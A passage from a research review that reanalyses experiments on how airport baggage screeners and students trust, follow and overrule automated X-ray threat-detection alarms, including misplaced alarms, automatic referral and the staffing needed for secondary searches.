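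The experiment was not an entirely fair test of explanations. Half the students who read that the machine confuses similar objects then saw false alarms on objects that looked nothing like a weapon. Students also got no feedback after the practice images, so they could not check the explanation against what the machine did. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that explaining errors increased trust in a military target detector, but their training included feedback on people's performance.

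The way someone describes a machine's accuracy can also affect how people use it. Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) told some volunteers that a system was right about 80% of the time and others that it failed 20% of the time. The positive wording made people rely on the system less when it raised no alarm, but did not change their compliance with its alarms or their overall performance.

In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 professional screeners either basic or detailed information about a prohibited-item detection system. The detailed information raised scores on a knowledge test, but it neither helped screeners explain why the system was right or wrong about particular X-ray images nor raised their trust ratings. Among screeners given the detailed information, those who liked working with technology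 trusted the system more. Staufer and colleagues think this suggests that the same facts may increase some screeners' trust and reduce others'.

Both experiments suggest that information alone is not enough. Longer training with examples and feedback might still help, and both teams recommend trying it.

### Showing how sure the machine is

An on-or-off alarm leaves out part of the machine's evidence, so a graded alarm, which also shows how confident the machine is, should help.

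Zhou tested this in the simulated subway checkpoint. The simple alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the machine classified with less certainty. The third arrangement, image on alarm only, hid the images the machine classified as safe. Each volunteer worked through 100 images with each arrangement, using a machine that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Zhou told them the machine's accuracy at the start.

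The study recruited 21 graduate students and analysed results from 18, six at each level of accuracy. Zhou explains only one of the three exclusions, a student who was less accurate than the machine and may have misunderstood the instructions. Because the study tests whether people do worse than the machine, excluding anyone for that reason may make the human contribution look larger than it was.

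With the simple alarm, volunteers' d′ rose with the machine's accuracy and reached about 2.8 at 90%. With the graded alarm, they did best at 80% and worst at 90%, where their average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone. The difference between the two alarms was significant only for the 90% machine.

Zhou's explanation is that fine distinctions lose their value when a machine is almost always right, and that the additional messages cause confusion. The experiment's own settings count against the first part. They imply the following share of images with a forbidden item behind each message:

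| Message | 70% accurate machine | 90% accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% | 89% |
| Warning | 41% | 43% |
| Possible safe | 20% | 22% |
| Safe | 9% | 2% |

With the 90% machine, an image marked "Possible safe" was over ten times as likely to contain a forbidden item as one marked "Safe". The graded alarm therefore gave volunteers more information than the simple one, but they did worse with it. Confusion may be the reason, but the two middle messages appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images, which is not many to explain such a large drop. With six people, chance could have played a large part. The result is a reason to test graded alarms carefully before adopting them, but not a good reason to reject them.

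The volunteers also rated each arrangement on five aspects of trust. At 70% accuracy, the graded alarm had the highest ratings for competence, faith and perceived reliability. At 80%, the simple alarm came first on all five aspects, and at 90%, image on alarm only did. Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, the one for perceived reliability at 90% (p = 0.025), so the apparent shift towards handing over more of the work as the machine improves may be due to chance. If there were no real differences, 15 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about half the time.

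Interviews after the experiment were consistent with the ratings. Volunteers with the 70% machine had little confidence in it, felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, and found it unacceptable for the machine to hide images. They wanted more information from it even if that took longer. Volunteers with the 90% machine were willing to follow its advice and became more comfortable with hidden images as they used it.

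The first group had good reason for its view. A machine that is right 70% of the time would hide 9 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, though the 90% machine would still hide 3. Zhou left this arrangement out of the comparison of d′ because hiding images changes the task, so the case for it rests on what the volunteers said they liked. Since they knew the machine's accuracy beforehand, their answers may reflect what Zhou told them as much as their own experience.

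### Trust after a run of errors

Experiments that average results over a whole session cannot show whether people regain trust in a machine after it fails. Findings from outside baggage screening are mixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, cite several studies in which lost trust was hard to restore, and one from 2024 in which it returned quickly and errors late in the session did little to reduce people's use of the advice.

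Their own experiment followed 280 online participants through a simulated baggage checkpoint. The AI first made a series of correct decisions to build trust, then several wrong ones in a row, either all false alarms or all misses. The errors were easy to recognise with a closer look, like those that seemed to reduce trust the most in the earlier experiments.

Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. One highlighted the parts of the X-ray image that most influenced the AI's decision, and the other showed similar past images. Some participants saw an explanation every time, some only for difficult images and some only on request.

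The kind of explanation affected how often participants followed the AI while it was making errors. The type of error affected how often they followed it afterwards and how often they checked its work, for example by asking for an explanation or the correct answer. Trust ratings instead depended on when the explanations appeared. A manager who used a questionnaire to judge a new display could therefore miss a change in how people respond to its errors.

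*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that used an X-ray screening task, tested whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear changed how people trusted and used an automated aid. The experiment produced some of these emotions, but they were not significantly related to trust or reliance. A person's general tendency to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at the start.

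### From students to screeners

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect. When an experimenter randomly assigns students to convincing or obvious false alarms and one group does worse, the type of false alarm is very probably the reason. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to a checkpoint.

The largest gap is in how often an alarm is true. Half of the alarms from Zhou's least accurate machine were true, and so were 56% of the recommendations to search in the experiment by Goodyear and colleagues. In the 2020 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, at least 72% of alarms were true, but at a prevalence of 2%, only about 16% of alarms from its 91% accurate machine would be. None of the three experiments therefore exposed students to mostly false alarms, which should produce a strong cry-wolf effect.

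The threats differ too. Chavaillaz and colleagues used only guns and knives because novices can recognise these, but not bombs, without training. They argue that easy targets match students' skill about as well as hard targets match screeners' skill. That may be true of the search itself, but a student can check whether a framed object is a gun by looking at it, whereas an explosives alarm often concerns a substance that nobody can identify by its shape.

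Training also changes which machine errors are easy to spot. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) found that certified screeners detected guns and knives better than students. A roller that fools a student may look plainly harmless to someone who has seen thousands of suitcases, so the screener would more easily recognize a false alarm about it. Screeners would probably make fewer needless searches as a result, but they might also think less of the machine.

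## Experiments with certified screeners on following alarms

Certified screeners know far more about X-ray images than students do, and European rules require them to spend at least six hours on image training and testing every six months. They can recognise some false alarms at a glance, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A screener who dismisses an alarm may have stopped trusting the machine or may have seen that the marked object is harmless.

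### Screeners and students with the same aid

In their 2019 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues gave 30 certified screeners and 31 students a task that both groups could do. They excluded one student from the analysis for poor detection. Each person inspected 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. About half of each group had an automated aid with three settings: no help, a red frame around the whole bag, or a red frame around the suspected weapon. Participants with the aid started with no help and could change the setting at any time.

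The aid was right 75% of the time. It raised an alarm on every image with a weapon, so half its errors were false alarms and half were alarms in the wrong place. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

Screeners followed the aid more than students did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Screeners reported a weapon on 76% of images with an alarm, compared with 58% for students. They also cleared 96% of images without an alarm, compared with 88% for students.

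Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experienced screeners are better at estimating how accurate an aid is, and so follow it when it is right. A simpler explanation is that both measures rise with detection skill, whatever a person thinks of the aid. The people who worked without the aid make it possible to estimate how much of the difference comes from skill alone:

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
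| d′ without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Hit rate without and with the aid (estimated) | 76%, 84% | 48%, 67% |
| False alarm rate without and with the aid (estimated) | 6%, 9% | 11%, 15% |
| Compliance expected from skill alone (estimated) | 62% | 41% |
| Compliance measured | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance expected from skill alone (estimated) | 94% | 89% |
| Reliance measured | 96% | 88% |

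The estimates use the group averages for d′ and response bias, and assume that the 75% refers to all images, in which case 80% of the images with an alarm contained a weapon. On these assumptions, skill alone would produce a compliance gap of about 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18 points the researchers measured. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that screeners trusted or understood the aid better.

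Both groups complied more often than their skill alone would predict, screeners by about 14 points and students by about 17. The aid seems to have influenced them about equally.

The aid clearly improved detection only for the students, whose d′ rose by 0.34, while the screeners' d′ hardly changed. But the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Students did improve significantly more than screeners at marking the right object. They correctly marked 57% of the weapons with the aid and 42% without it, compared with 78% and 74% for the screeners.

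The aid influenced screeners even though their d′ stayed nearly constant. They reported weapons more readily with it, so their estimated hit rate and false alarm rate both rose. The paper's discussion section describes a shift towards fewer reports, but this conflicts with its results.

This shift matters because d′ tends to fall when screeners become readier to report threats, as Sterchi and colleagues found. They recommend also calculating a measure that allows the evidence to vary more among threat images than among harmless ones:

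dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence among harmless images divided by its spread among threat images. If the two spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. In an experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at about 0.5. With that value, the screeners' dₐ in the 2019 experiment rises from about 1.9 without the aid to 2.1 with it, and the students' rises from 0.7 to 1.2. Screeners may therefore have gained a little from the aid after all, though much less than students did.

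### What experience changes

Three of the 15 screeners who could use the aid never switched it on, while all 15 students used it. The screeners needed it less, since guns and knives are fairly easy for them to find. They rated their confidence in their own ability at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the students. But because the session began with no help, these three may have left the setting as it was. In groups of 15, a difference of three people could also easily be due to chance.

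Chavaillaz and colleagues propose that students use an aid as a guide, while screeners form their own opinion first and use the aid to confirm it. They did not ask participants how they used the aid, so their evidence is indirect. Screeners with more months on the job tended to trust the aid more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.27) and not significant.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of long experience, because the screeners had worked for 16 months on average and none for more than three years. They were about 19 years older than the students, so age could account for part of any difference between the groups.

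### Ignoring true alarms

Explosives are a harder test of whether screeners follow alarms, because screeners are less able to check them by eye. Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated explosives detection systems. The images contained guns, knives, complete bombs or explosive material on its own, which is harder to recognise than a complete bomb.

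The experiment compared three systems. One resembled the multi-view machines then in use at airports, and another had a higher alarm threshold. The third imitated an airport that switches the detection software on for only a quarter of bags, chosen according to the risk of the passenger and flight. CASRA published these figures in a summary by the lead researcher:

| | Typical multi-view system | Higher threshold | On for a quarter of bags |
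|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Alarms that were true | about 30% | about 50% | about 30% |
| Alarms that screeners followed | 28% | 48% | 32% |
| Alarms that would be true at 2% prevalence | 8% | 20% | 8% |

The d′ values and the last row follow from the hit rates and false alarm rates.

The share of alarms that screeners followed was almost exactly the share that were true. This looks like probability matching, a habit of following alarms in proportion to how often they are right, but a perfect screener who ignored the machine would have similar scores. An imperfect screener could also follow 28% of alarms overall by following 70% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The overall compliance rate therefore cannot show whether false alarms made screeners ignore true ones.

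With the typical system, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on the difficult targets, which were explosive material on its own. The machine marked 86% of this material, so the screeners reported about 43% of it after an alarm. Even if they had found every piece the machine missed, the joint hit rate would have been no more than 57%. Sending every marked bag to secondary search would have caught at least 86%.

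Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. Hättenschwiler and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 with older single-view machines, and aviation authorities wanted to know whether it also applied to multi-view machines.

The same screeners did much better with complete bombs. The joint hit rate was between 79% and 88%, depending on the system. With the system that marked only 21% of the explosives, screeners must have found at least 73% of the unmarked bombs.

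Dismissing alarms also prevented many needless searches. With the typical system, screeners cleared most of the machine's false alarms, and the joint false alarm rate was about the same as with the two systems whose own rate was 5%. Screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

Hügli and colleagues advise airports to give screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of a machine's alarms are true. At a prevalence of 2%, this would apply to all three systems. It would even apply to a CT system with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, since only about 25% of its alarms would be true. The advice covers almost any explosives detection system at a working checkpoint.

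### Harder images and the same machine

Testing how image difficulty affects compliance requires keeping the machine's alarms the same, as Huegli and colleagues did in a 2022 experiment. They recruited 100 screeners from an international airport and analysed data from 98. All the threats were inside electronic devices. One group saw the devices on their own in trays, and another saw them inside packed bags, where objects are harder to make out. A third group saw them in trays without help from a machine.

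The simulated explosives detection system marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 harmless images, so only 26% of its 46 alarms were true. Screeners learned the system's hit rate and false alarm rate at the start and practised on 56 images with feedback, but received no feedback in the main test.

The paper gives two figures for the machine's accuracy. One, 90%, is the share of the 384 images in which it was right about whether explosives were present. The other, 83%, seems to be a simple average of its accuracy on bombs (75%) and on all other images (91%). Counting the unmarked guns and knives as errors would give nearly the same result, 82%, but an explosives detection system does not look for those. The published false alarm rate of 9% covers all images without explosives, including those of guns and knives. For harmless images alone, the rate was 10%.

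Screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms when the devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. The researchers assigned the screeners to the two groups at random, and the machine made the same number of hits and false alarms in both, so the difference probably came from the difficulty of the images.

Both groups dismissed most of the false alarms, 87% in trays and 92% in bags. Screeners who saw the devices in trays accepted 58% of the true alarms and 13% of the false ones. If they had followed 26% of alarms at random, they would have accepted 26% of both, so they were using the image to decide.

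### Missing what the machine has not marked

The screeners also missed most of the bombs that the machine had not marked, 60% in trays and 82% in bags. Huegli and colleagues call these misses omission errors caused by relying too much on the machine, although they also consider the high reliance rational. Only four of the 338 images without an alarm contained a bomb.

The same people followed too few alarms and relied too much on the absence of an alarm. Both errors can arise without any opinion of the machine, whereas distrust alone should have made them check unmarked images more carefully. A screener who recognises 40% of the bombs and pays no attention to the software would ignore 60% of the true alarms and miss 60% of the unmarked bombs. A researcher who looked only at compliance and reliance could conclude that this screener distrusted the alarms and trusted the machine when it raised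 none.

The actual screeners paid some attention to alarms. They reported 58% of the marked bombs and 40% of the unmarked ones in trays, and 46% and 18% in bags. If the marked and unmarked bombs were equally hard to recognise, an alarm raised the chance of a report by 18 percentage points in trays and 28 in bags. The alarms may therefore have influenced the bag group more, even though it followed fewer of them.

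These figures are uncertain because each screener saw only four unmarked bombs. One decision changed a screener's score by 25 percentage points, and four images may by chance have been unusually hard or easy.

The experiment also does not show how many of these misses the machine caused. Screeners with the machine missed 46% of the bombs in trays, and screeners without it missed even more. No comparison group screened bags without the machine. Screeners would probably have missed some of the 82% anyway.

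Screeners found many more of the bombs the machine missed when those bombs were easier to recognise. In one condition of the 2020 experiment, they found at least 73% of them. In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues used a machine with the same 75% hit rate. Together, the screeners and the machine found 90 to 93% of the bombs, so the screeners found at least 60% of those the machine missed.

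Theories of trust differ on how false alarms affect reliance. In the 2022 experiment, 74% of the machine's alarms were false, but screeners still cleared 91% of the harmless tray images and 97% of the harmless bag images that the machine left unmarked. This fits Meyer's view that people judge alarms and the absence of alarms separately. The support is weak, though, because screeners who could see that an image was harmless would have cleared it whatever they thought of the machine.

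### Screener and machine together

The joint hit rate combines the bombs screeners reported after an alarm with those they found without one. For devices in trays, it is 0.75 × 58% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 54%. For devices in bags, it is 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 18%, or about 39%.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint hit rate for bombs | 54% | 39% | 75% |
| Joint false alarm rate | 9% | 4% | 10% |
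| d′ | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

For trays, searching every marked item would have caught 21 more bombs in every 100 than the screeners did, with almost the same false alarm rate. For bags, it would have caught 36 more in every 100, but with nearly three times as many needless searches.

The d′ values allow for this difference in false alarms. The machine alone scores higher than both groups of screeners on d′ and on the measure that Sterchi and colleagues recommend. The group with bags has a slightly higher d′ than the other group, but a lower score on the recommended measure, at about 0.8 compared with 0.9.

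The comparison is somewhat unfair to the screeners, who were also looking for guns and knives. In trays, most of their false alarms came from images that the machine had not marked, and they probably suspected weapons in some of these. An airport that searched only the items flagged by both the machine and the screener would have avoided these false alarms. Its hit rate would have been about 44% for trays and 35% for bags, with false alarm rates of about 1.3% and 0.8%. In both cases d′ is about 2, much the same as the machine's.

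Overruling the alarms therefore had about the same effect as raising the machine's threshold. It cut needless searches by about 90%, but it also meant that screeners missed 40% to 55% of the bombs the machine had flagged. This could make sense at a checkpoint without the staff for more searches. Otherwise it is a poor trade-off, given the harm a missed bomb could do.

When the devices were in trays, however, screeners with the machine detected significantly more bombs than those without it, although their false alarm rate nearly doubled. They were no worse at detecting guns and knives.

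### Resistance or uncertainty

In both the 2020 and 2022 experiments, screeners followed true alarms much more often than false ones. This suggests that they weren't simply resisting automated help, because screeners who had decided not to act on alarms would have followed true and false ones about equally rarely.

The 2020 experiment is the better test because the same screeners, using the same machine, saw both complete bombs and explosive material on its own. They had experienced the same false alarms in both cases but followed more of the true alarms on complete bombs. This suggests that screeners followed an alarm when they could see why the machine had raised it and often dismissed it when they could not. A general refusal to cooperate with the machine cannot explain the difference.

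The false alarms may still have mattered. When a screener cannot identify a marked object, the machine's past errors make it easier to assume that the alarm is false, which is how Huegli and colleagues explain the lower compliance when devices were in bags. On this view, the cry-wolf effect occurs mainly when a screener is unsure what the image shows.

The instructions may have encouraged this assumption. Screeners had to say whether an image contained a prohibited item. Only 26% of the alarms in 2022 were true, so someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would answer no whenever they couldn't tell from the image. At a checkpoint, it is better to ask whether the bag should be searched, and a 26% chance of a bomb justifies a search. A screener may therefore ignore an alarm because of the question they were asked, without being hostile to the machine.

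The images in the 2022 experiment suggest another reason. According to the paper's appendix, the machine marked 12 of the 16 devices containing a bomb (75%), but also 34 of the 48 harmless devices (71%). It marked none of the 288 images without an electronic device, and it left the devices with guns and knives unmarked. A frame was therefore a good sign that the image contained a device, which screeners could already see, but it was little help in judging whether the device contained a bomb.

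For bombs and harmless devices alone, the machine's d′ was about 0.1. The screeners' d′ was about 1.3 in trays and 1.2 in bags, assuming they treated unmarked harmless devices like other unmarked harmless images. Screeners who noticed that the machine marked most devices had good reason to give its frames little weight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that screeners disregarded useful information, although searching every marked bag would have caught more bombs in this set of images.

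The 2025 experiment is also evidence against resistance. Its machine had the same hit rate as the one in 2022 and a similar false alarm rate, but screeners must have followed at least 87% of the true alarms to reach a joint hit rate of 90% or more. The higher compliance could reflect clearer threats, more believable alarms or both, because the bombs were easier to recognise than those in 2022 and 60% of the machine's alarms were true, compared with 26% in 2022. The screeners also came from a different sample, with an average age of 41 instead of 28.

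An experiment could separate these explanations by showing screeners the same marked explosives and varying only the number of false alarms on other bags. If screeners followed fewer of the true alarms as false alarms increased, that would be a cry-wolf effect. If their compliance stayed the same, the problem would lie in recognising the threat.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

In 2022, Huegli and colleagues used questionnaires from 59 screeners to test whether those who trusted the machine least ignored the most alarms, as would be expected if distrust were the reason for ignoring them. None of the six correlations between trust and behaviour was significant. The correlation between trust and compliance with true alarms was −0.22, so screeners who trusted the machine more tended, if anything, to follow slightly fewer true alarms.

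Trust did not predict the screeners' behaviour in the 2019 experiment either. The correlation between their trust ratings and compliance was close to zero, whereas students with higher ratings complied more (r = 0.56). The screeners' average rating was 4.3 out of 7 and the students' was 4.0, despite the large difference in compliance. The published p-value for the difference in ratings is 0.079, whereas the group figures give about 0.4, but neither is significant.

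The analysis included only 12 screeners, so this contrast is weak evidence that experience weakens the link between trust and behaviour. In a group of that size, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be significant, so even one as strong as the students' would not have been.

Research on other kinds of automation also finds a weak connection between trust and dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted a machine and how much they depended on it. The average correlation was quite low. When experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

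One reason for the gap is that compliance and reliance partly measure detection skill. A screener who trusts the machine may still dismiss a frame around something that looks harmless. In the 2025 experiment, screeners rated their trust at only about 3 out of 7, but the joint hit rate for bombs was above 90%.

Another reason is that screeners give one overall opinion in a questionnaire after the session, but decide whether to follow an alarm separately for each image. A screener may reasonably think a system is unreliable in general and still act on an alarm that looks convincing. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who could not judge the alarms relied on rules of thumb, which need not reflect how much they trusted the machine.

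Each screener in the 2022 experiment saw only 12 true alarms and four unmarked bombs, so chance had a large effect on individual scores, which also hides any real link between trust and following alarms. The correlations make it unlikely that differences in trust explain much of why some screeners followed more alarms than others, though they do not prove that trust is irrelevant. A trust questionnaire would be a poor way to find the screeners who dismiss true alarms. An airport would learn more by recording screeners' decisions on true and false alarms separately, with enough test images to score each person fairly.

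## Experiments with certified screeners on misplaced alarms and automatic referral

An alarm may mark a harmless item while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag, so a screener can be right to dismiss the alarm and still clear a bag that needed a search. Huegli and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to measure the harm from such misplaced alarms.

### The same machine with different errors

The researchers tested 112 screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99, leaving out seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data. Each screener judged 534 images of packed bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Screeners had 15 seconds per image and had to click on a suspicious object before reporting it.

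The simulated machine marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. The researchers randomly divided the screeners into three groups, which differed only in where the wrong alarms appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags, another only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a mixed group saw both kinds equally often.

| | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Misplaced alarms | Mixed |
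|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms on bombs | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong alarms on harmless bags | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong alarms on bags with a knife | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Marked bags that contained any prohibited item | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Joint hit rate for bombs | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Average trust rating (out of 7) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Screeners were told the machine's hit rate and false alarm rate at the start. They were also warned in the instructions that a frame might mark a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere, but not told how often this would happen. They then practised on 66 images with feedback, using a machine that made the same kinds of error as in the main test.

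### More missed knives

Knife detection was about 8 percentage points lower in both groups that saw misplaced alarms than in the group that saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags. Guns are easier to find because they are larger and vary less in shape. Misplaced alarms alone did not significantly reduce gun detection, but screeners who saw both kinds of wrong alarm found fewer guns than those who saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags.

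Bomb detection did not differ significantly between the groups, so screeners kept using true alarms well even when other alarms were misleading. But none of the bags with misplaced alarms contained a bomb, so the experiment did not test whether a frame in the wrong place can distract a screener from a bomb too.

The 8-point loss is an average over all 32 knives, and most of them had no misplaced alarm in the mixed group. If the whole loss came from images with misplaced alarms, each such alarm lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points in the group that saw only misplaced alarms and about 32 points in the mixed group. These are rough estimates because the paper does not give separate hit rates for knives with and without a misplaced alarm.

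Huegli and colleagues suggest a reason for such a difference. When every wrong alarm meant a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag, screeners could learn to keep looking after they had dismissed a frame. In the mixed group, the bag was often harmless. A real checkpoint is more like the mixed group, although almost all wrong alarms there fall on harmless bags.

Misplaced alarms are also much less common at a checkpoint than in the experiment, where they affected a quarter or half of the knives. A machine with a false alarm rate of 7% would put a misplaced alarm on about 7% of bags with a knife, if it raises false alarms on these bags as often as on others. Based on the estimates above, screeners would miss one or two more knives in every 100. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they would miss three to six more.

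Huegli and colleagues expect each misplaced alarm to do more harm at work than in the experiments, because screeners at work see far fewer threats and tend to miss a larger share of them. The loss at work could therefore exceed these figures. Either way, a machine with fewer false alarms would reduce it.

Earlier studies found larger effects. Goh's students missed most targets when the machine marked the wrong place, and radiologists looking for breast cancer have shown a similar weakness. Those studies used greyscale images, and Huegli and colleagues think the colours in their images may have helped screeners notice the knives. In their 2022 experiment, alarms did not impair the detection of guns and knives, but the machine never marked a bag containing either.

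### Why screeners may stop looking

A misplaced alarm may cause screeners to stop searching too soon. The screener looks at the framed object, decides it is harmless, and clears the bag without properly searching the rest of the image. Radiologists make a similar error when they find one abnormality and miss a second. Such errors are more common when the two targets look different, as a suspected explosive and a knife do, and when a distracting object stands out, as the red frame around an alarmed object is meant to.

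The response times neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Screeners who gave up early should have decided faster, but response times did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the researchers compared median times over all images of each kind, and a change on 8 or 16 of the 32 knife images might hardly move the median. The time spent checking the frame could also cancel out the time saved by stopping early.

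Eye tracking could show whether screeners never looked at the missed knives or looked at them without recognising them. Screeners who never looked would need to search the image more thoroughly, but telling them to inspect the whole image would do little good if the problem was recognition. In that case, more practice with knives might help.

CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment on prohibited-item detection systems to find out how much a correct frame improves detection, whether screeners do worse when the system misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less when the system helps them. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it described the experiment, and no results appear to have been published since. The announced questions do not include misplaced alarms, but the answer to the second question would help show how many omission errors the system itself causes.

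### The case against complacency

Complacency means checking a machine's work too little because it seems dependable. Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners were not complacent. The screeners followed true alarms far more often than wrong ones, and the group whose wrong alarms were all misplaced followed the fewest wrong alarms. Only 48 of the machine's 80 alarms were correct, and the researchers say screeners cannot become complacent with a machine that is wrong this often.

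The difference between true and wrong alarms is good evidence that screeners judged each frame for themselves. The comparison between groups is weaker evidence, because screeners counted as complying only if they clicked on the marked object. In the group with misplaced alarms, every wrongly marked bag also contained a gun or knife, so a screener who found the weapon would click on that instead. This would lower compliance with wrong alarms even if the screener had no opinion of the frame.

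The missed knives are also consistent with screeners judging the alarms carefully, and even doubting the frame, but searching the rest of the bag poorly.

Trust ratings were about the same in all three groups, so they do not help to explain the missed knives. The share of correct explosives alarms was also the same in each group, at 60%. Huegli and colleagues think that screeners based their trust on how well the machine found bombs and that misplaced alarms did not affect that trust.

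### Taking the decision away from the screener

The paper recommends automatic referral, in which every bag with an explosives alarm goes to secondary search. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), which summarises the same experiment for airports, instead recommends giving screeners clear instructions to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The paper's abstract presents the two measures as alternatives.

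The experiment did not test either remedy. All three groups could dismiss alarms, and no group had special instructions to search the whole image. But a simple reminder may not be enough, because the screeners who saw misplaced alarms missed more knives even though they already knew that an alarm could be misplaced and had practised with feedback.

Automatic referral would at least send the bag with the overlooked knife to a search. A hand search would probably find the knife, but a test for traces of explosives would not.

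Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested automatic referral directly in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. In two experiments with screeners from two international airports, they compared screening without automated detection, on-screen alarm resolution and automatic referral. Screeners and machine together detected explosives best with automatic referral, but there were slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

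Part of this advantage follows from the rule itself, since screeners can no longer dismiss the machine's hits. The experiments were needed to find out how many hits screeners dismiss when they resolve alarms on the screen, and how many extra searches it takes to prevent this.

Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without help, and the machine improved only their detection of explosive material that was not part of a bomb. With the machine's help, screeners with less than a year in the job became substantially better at detecting both. Screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

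*Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, reports that when screeners could overrule the alarms, the machine improved the detection of complete bombs only for inexperienced screeners. For explosive material on its own, the machine improved detection only when screeners could not overrule it. This agrees with the 2020 experiment, in which screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on such material.

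Automatic referral therefore helps most when screeners are least able to judge whether an alarm is correct. In the 2022 experiment, where the bombs were hard to recognise, searching every marked item as well as those that screeners picked out themselves would have caught about 30 to 40 more bombs in every 100. In the 2025 experiment, the screeners and the machine already found 90 to 93% of the bombs, so automatic referral could have added at most 7 to 10 in every 100. Airports can't choose which threats they face, which is a reason to plan for bombs that are hard to recognise.

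### Staff and queues

Huegli and colleagues estimate that airports with CT systems and a false alarm rate of about 5% could search every alarmed bag without extra staff. They rely on a 2015 computer simulation by Sterchi and Schwaninger. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018) reports that the simulation used data from an experiment with screeners and an analysis of their work, and ran each of 192 combinations of conditions for 200 simulated hours. Fewer passengers passed through as the machine's false alarm rate rose, but faster alarm resolution and screeners who raised few false alarms themselves partly offset this.

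Hotes and Fischer (2018), in *Untersuchung der kapazitiven Auswirkungen einer Variation im Personaleinsatz*, simulated one security lane with the layout planned for Berlin Brandenburg Airport. They used process times measured at a working airport, varied the share of trays sent to secondary search, and reported the loss of throughput in passengers per hour.

| Trays sent to secondary search | Passengers per hour with one searcher | Passengers per hour with two searchers | Time a single searcher was busy |
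|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 155 | 164 | 48% |
| 10% | 144 | 167 | 94% |
| 16% | 78 | 145 | 100% |

With one searcher, raising the share from 4% to 10% reduced throughput by 11 passengers an hour, or about 7%. Raising it to 16% halved the lane's capacity, because trays waiting for a search filled the belt and blocked those behind them. A second searcher made little difference at 4% but nearly doubled the number of passengers an hour at 16%.

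Each figure is the average of only three runs, which varied a good deal. At 10% with one searcher, the runs ranged from 126 to 160 passengers, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The model also assumes passengers are always waiting, so its results apply to busy times. A lane with few passengers could search more bags without causing a queue.

To apply these results to automatic referral, an airport has to add the bags that screeners pick out themselves. Hotes and Fischer cite average false alarm rates for screeners of 2.5 to 4.9%, lower for those with more training. If screeners and the machine made their errors independently, and each alarm concerned one tray, the share of harmless trays going to secondary search would be as follows:

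| Machine's false alarm rate | Harmless trays sent to secondary search |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7 to 10% |
| 7% | 9 to 12% |
| 20% | 22 to 24% |

One searcher could probably keep up with a 5% machine, but would have little time to spare during a rush. With a 7% machine, an airport would probably want a second searcher at busy times. A 20% machine is beyond the range that Hotes and Fischer simulated, and even two searchers probably could not prevent long queues.

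The estimate for CT systems also leaves out prohibited-item software. Huegli and colleagues suggest adding it and resolving all the alarms in secondary search, again without more staff. But if both systems had a false alarm rate of 5% and made unrelated errors, together they would flag almost 10% of harmless bags, before screeners flagged any themselves. A single searcher would be busy nearly all the time. The claim that no extra staff are needed is more convincing for explosives alarms alone.

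### What the screener can no longer do

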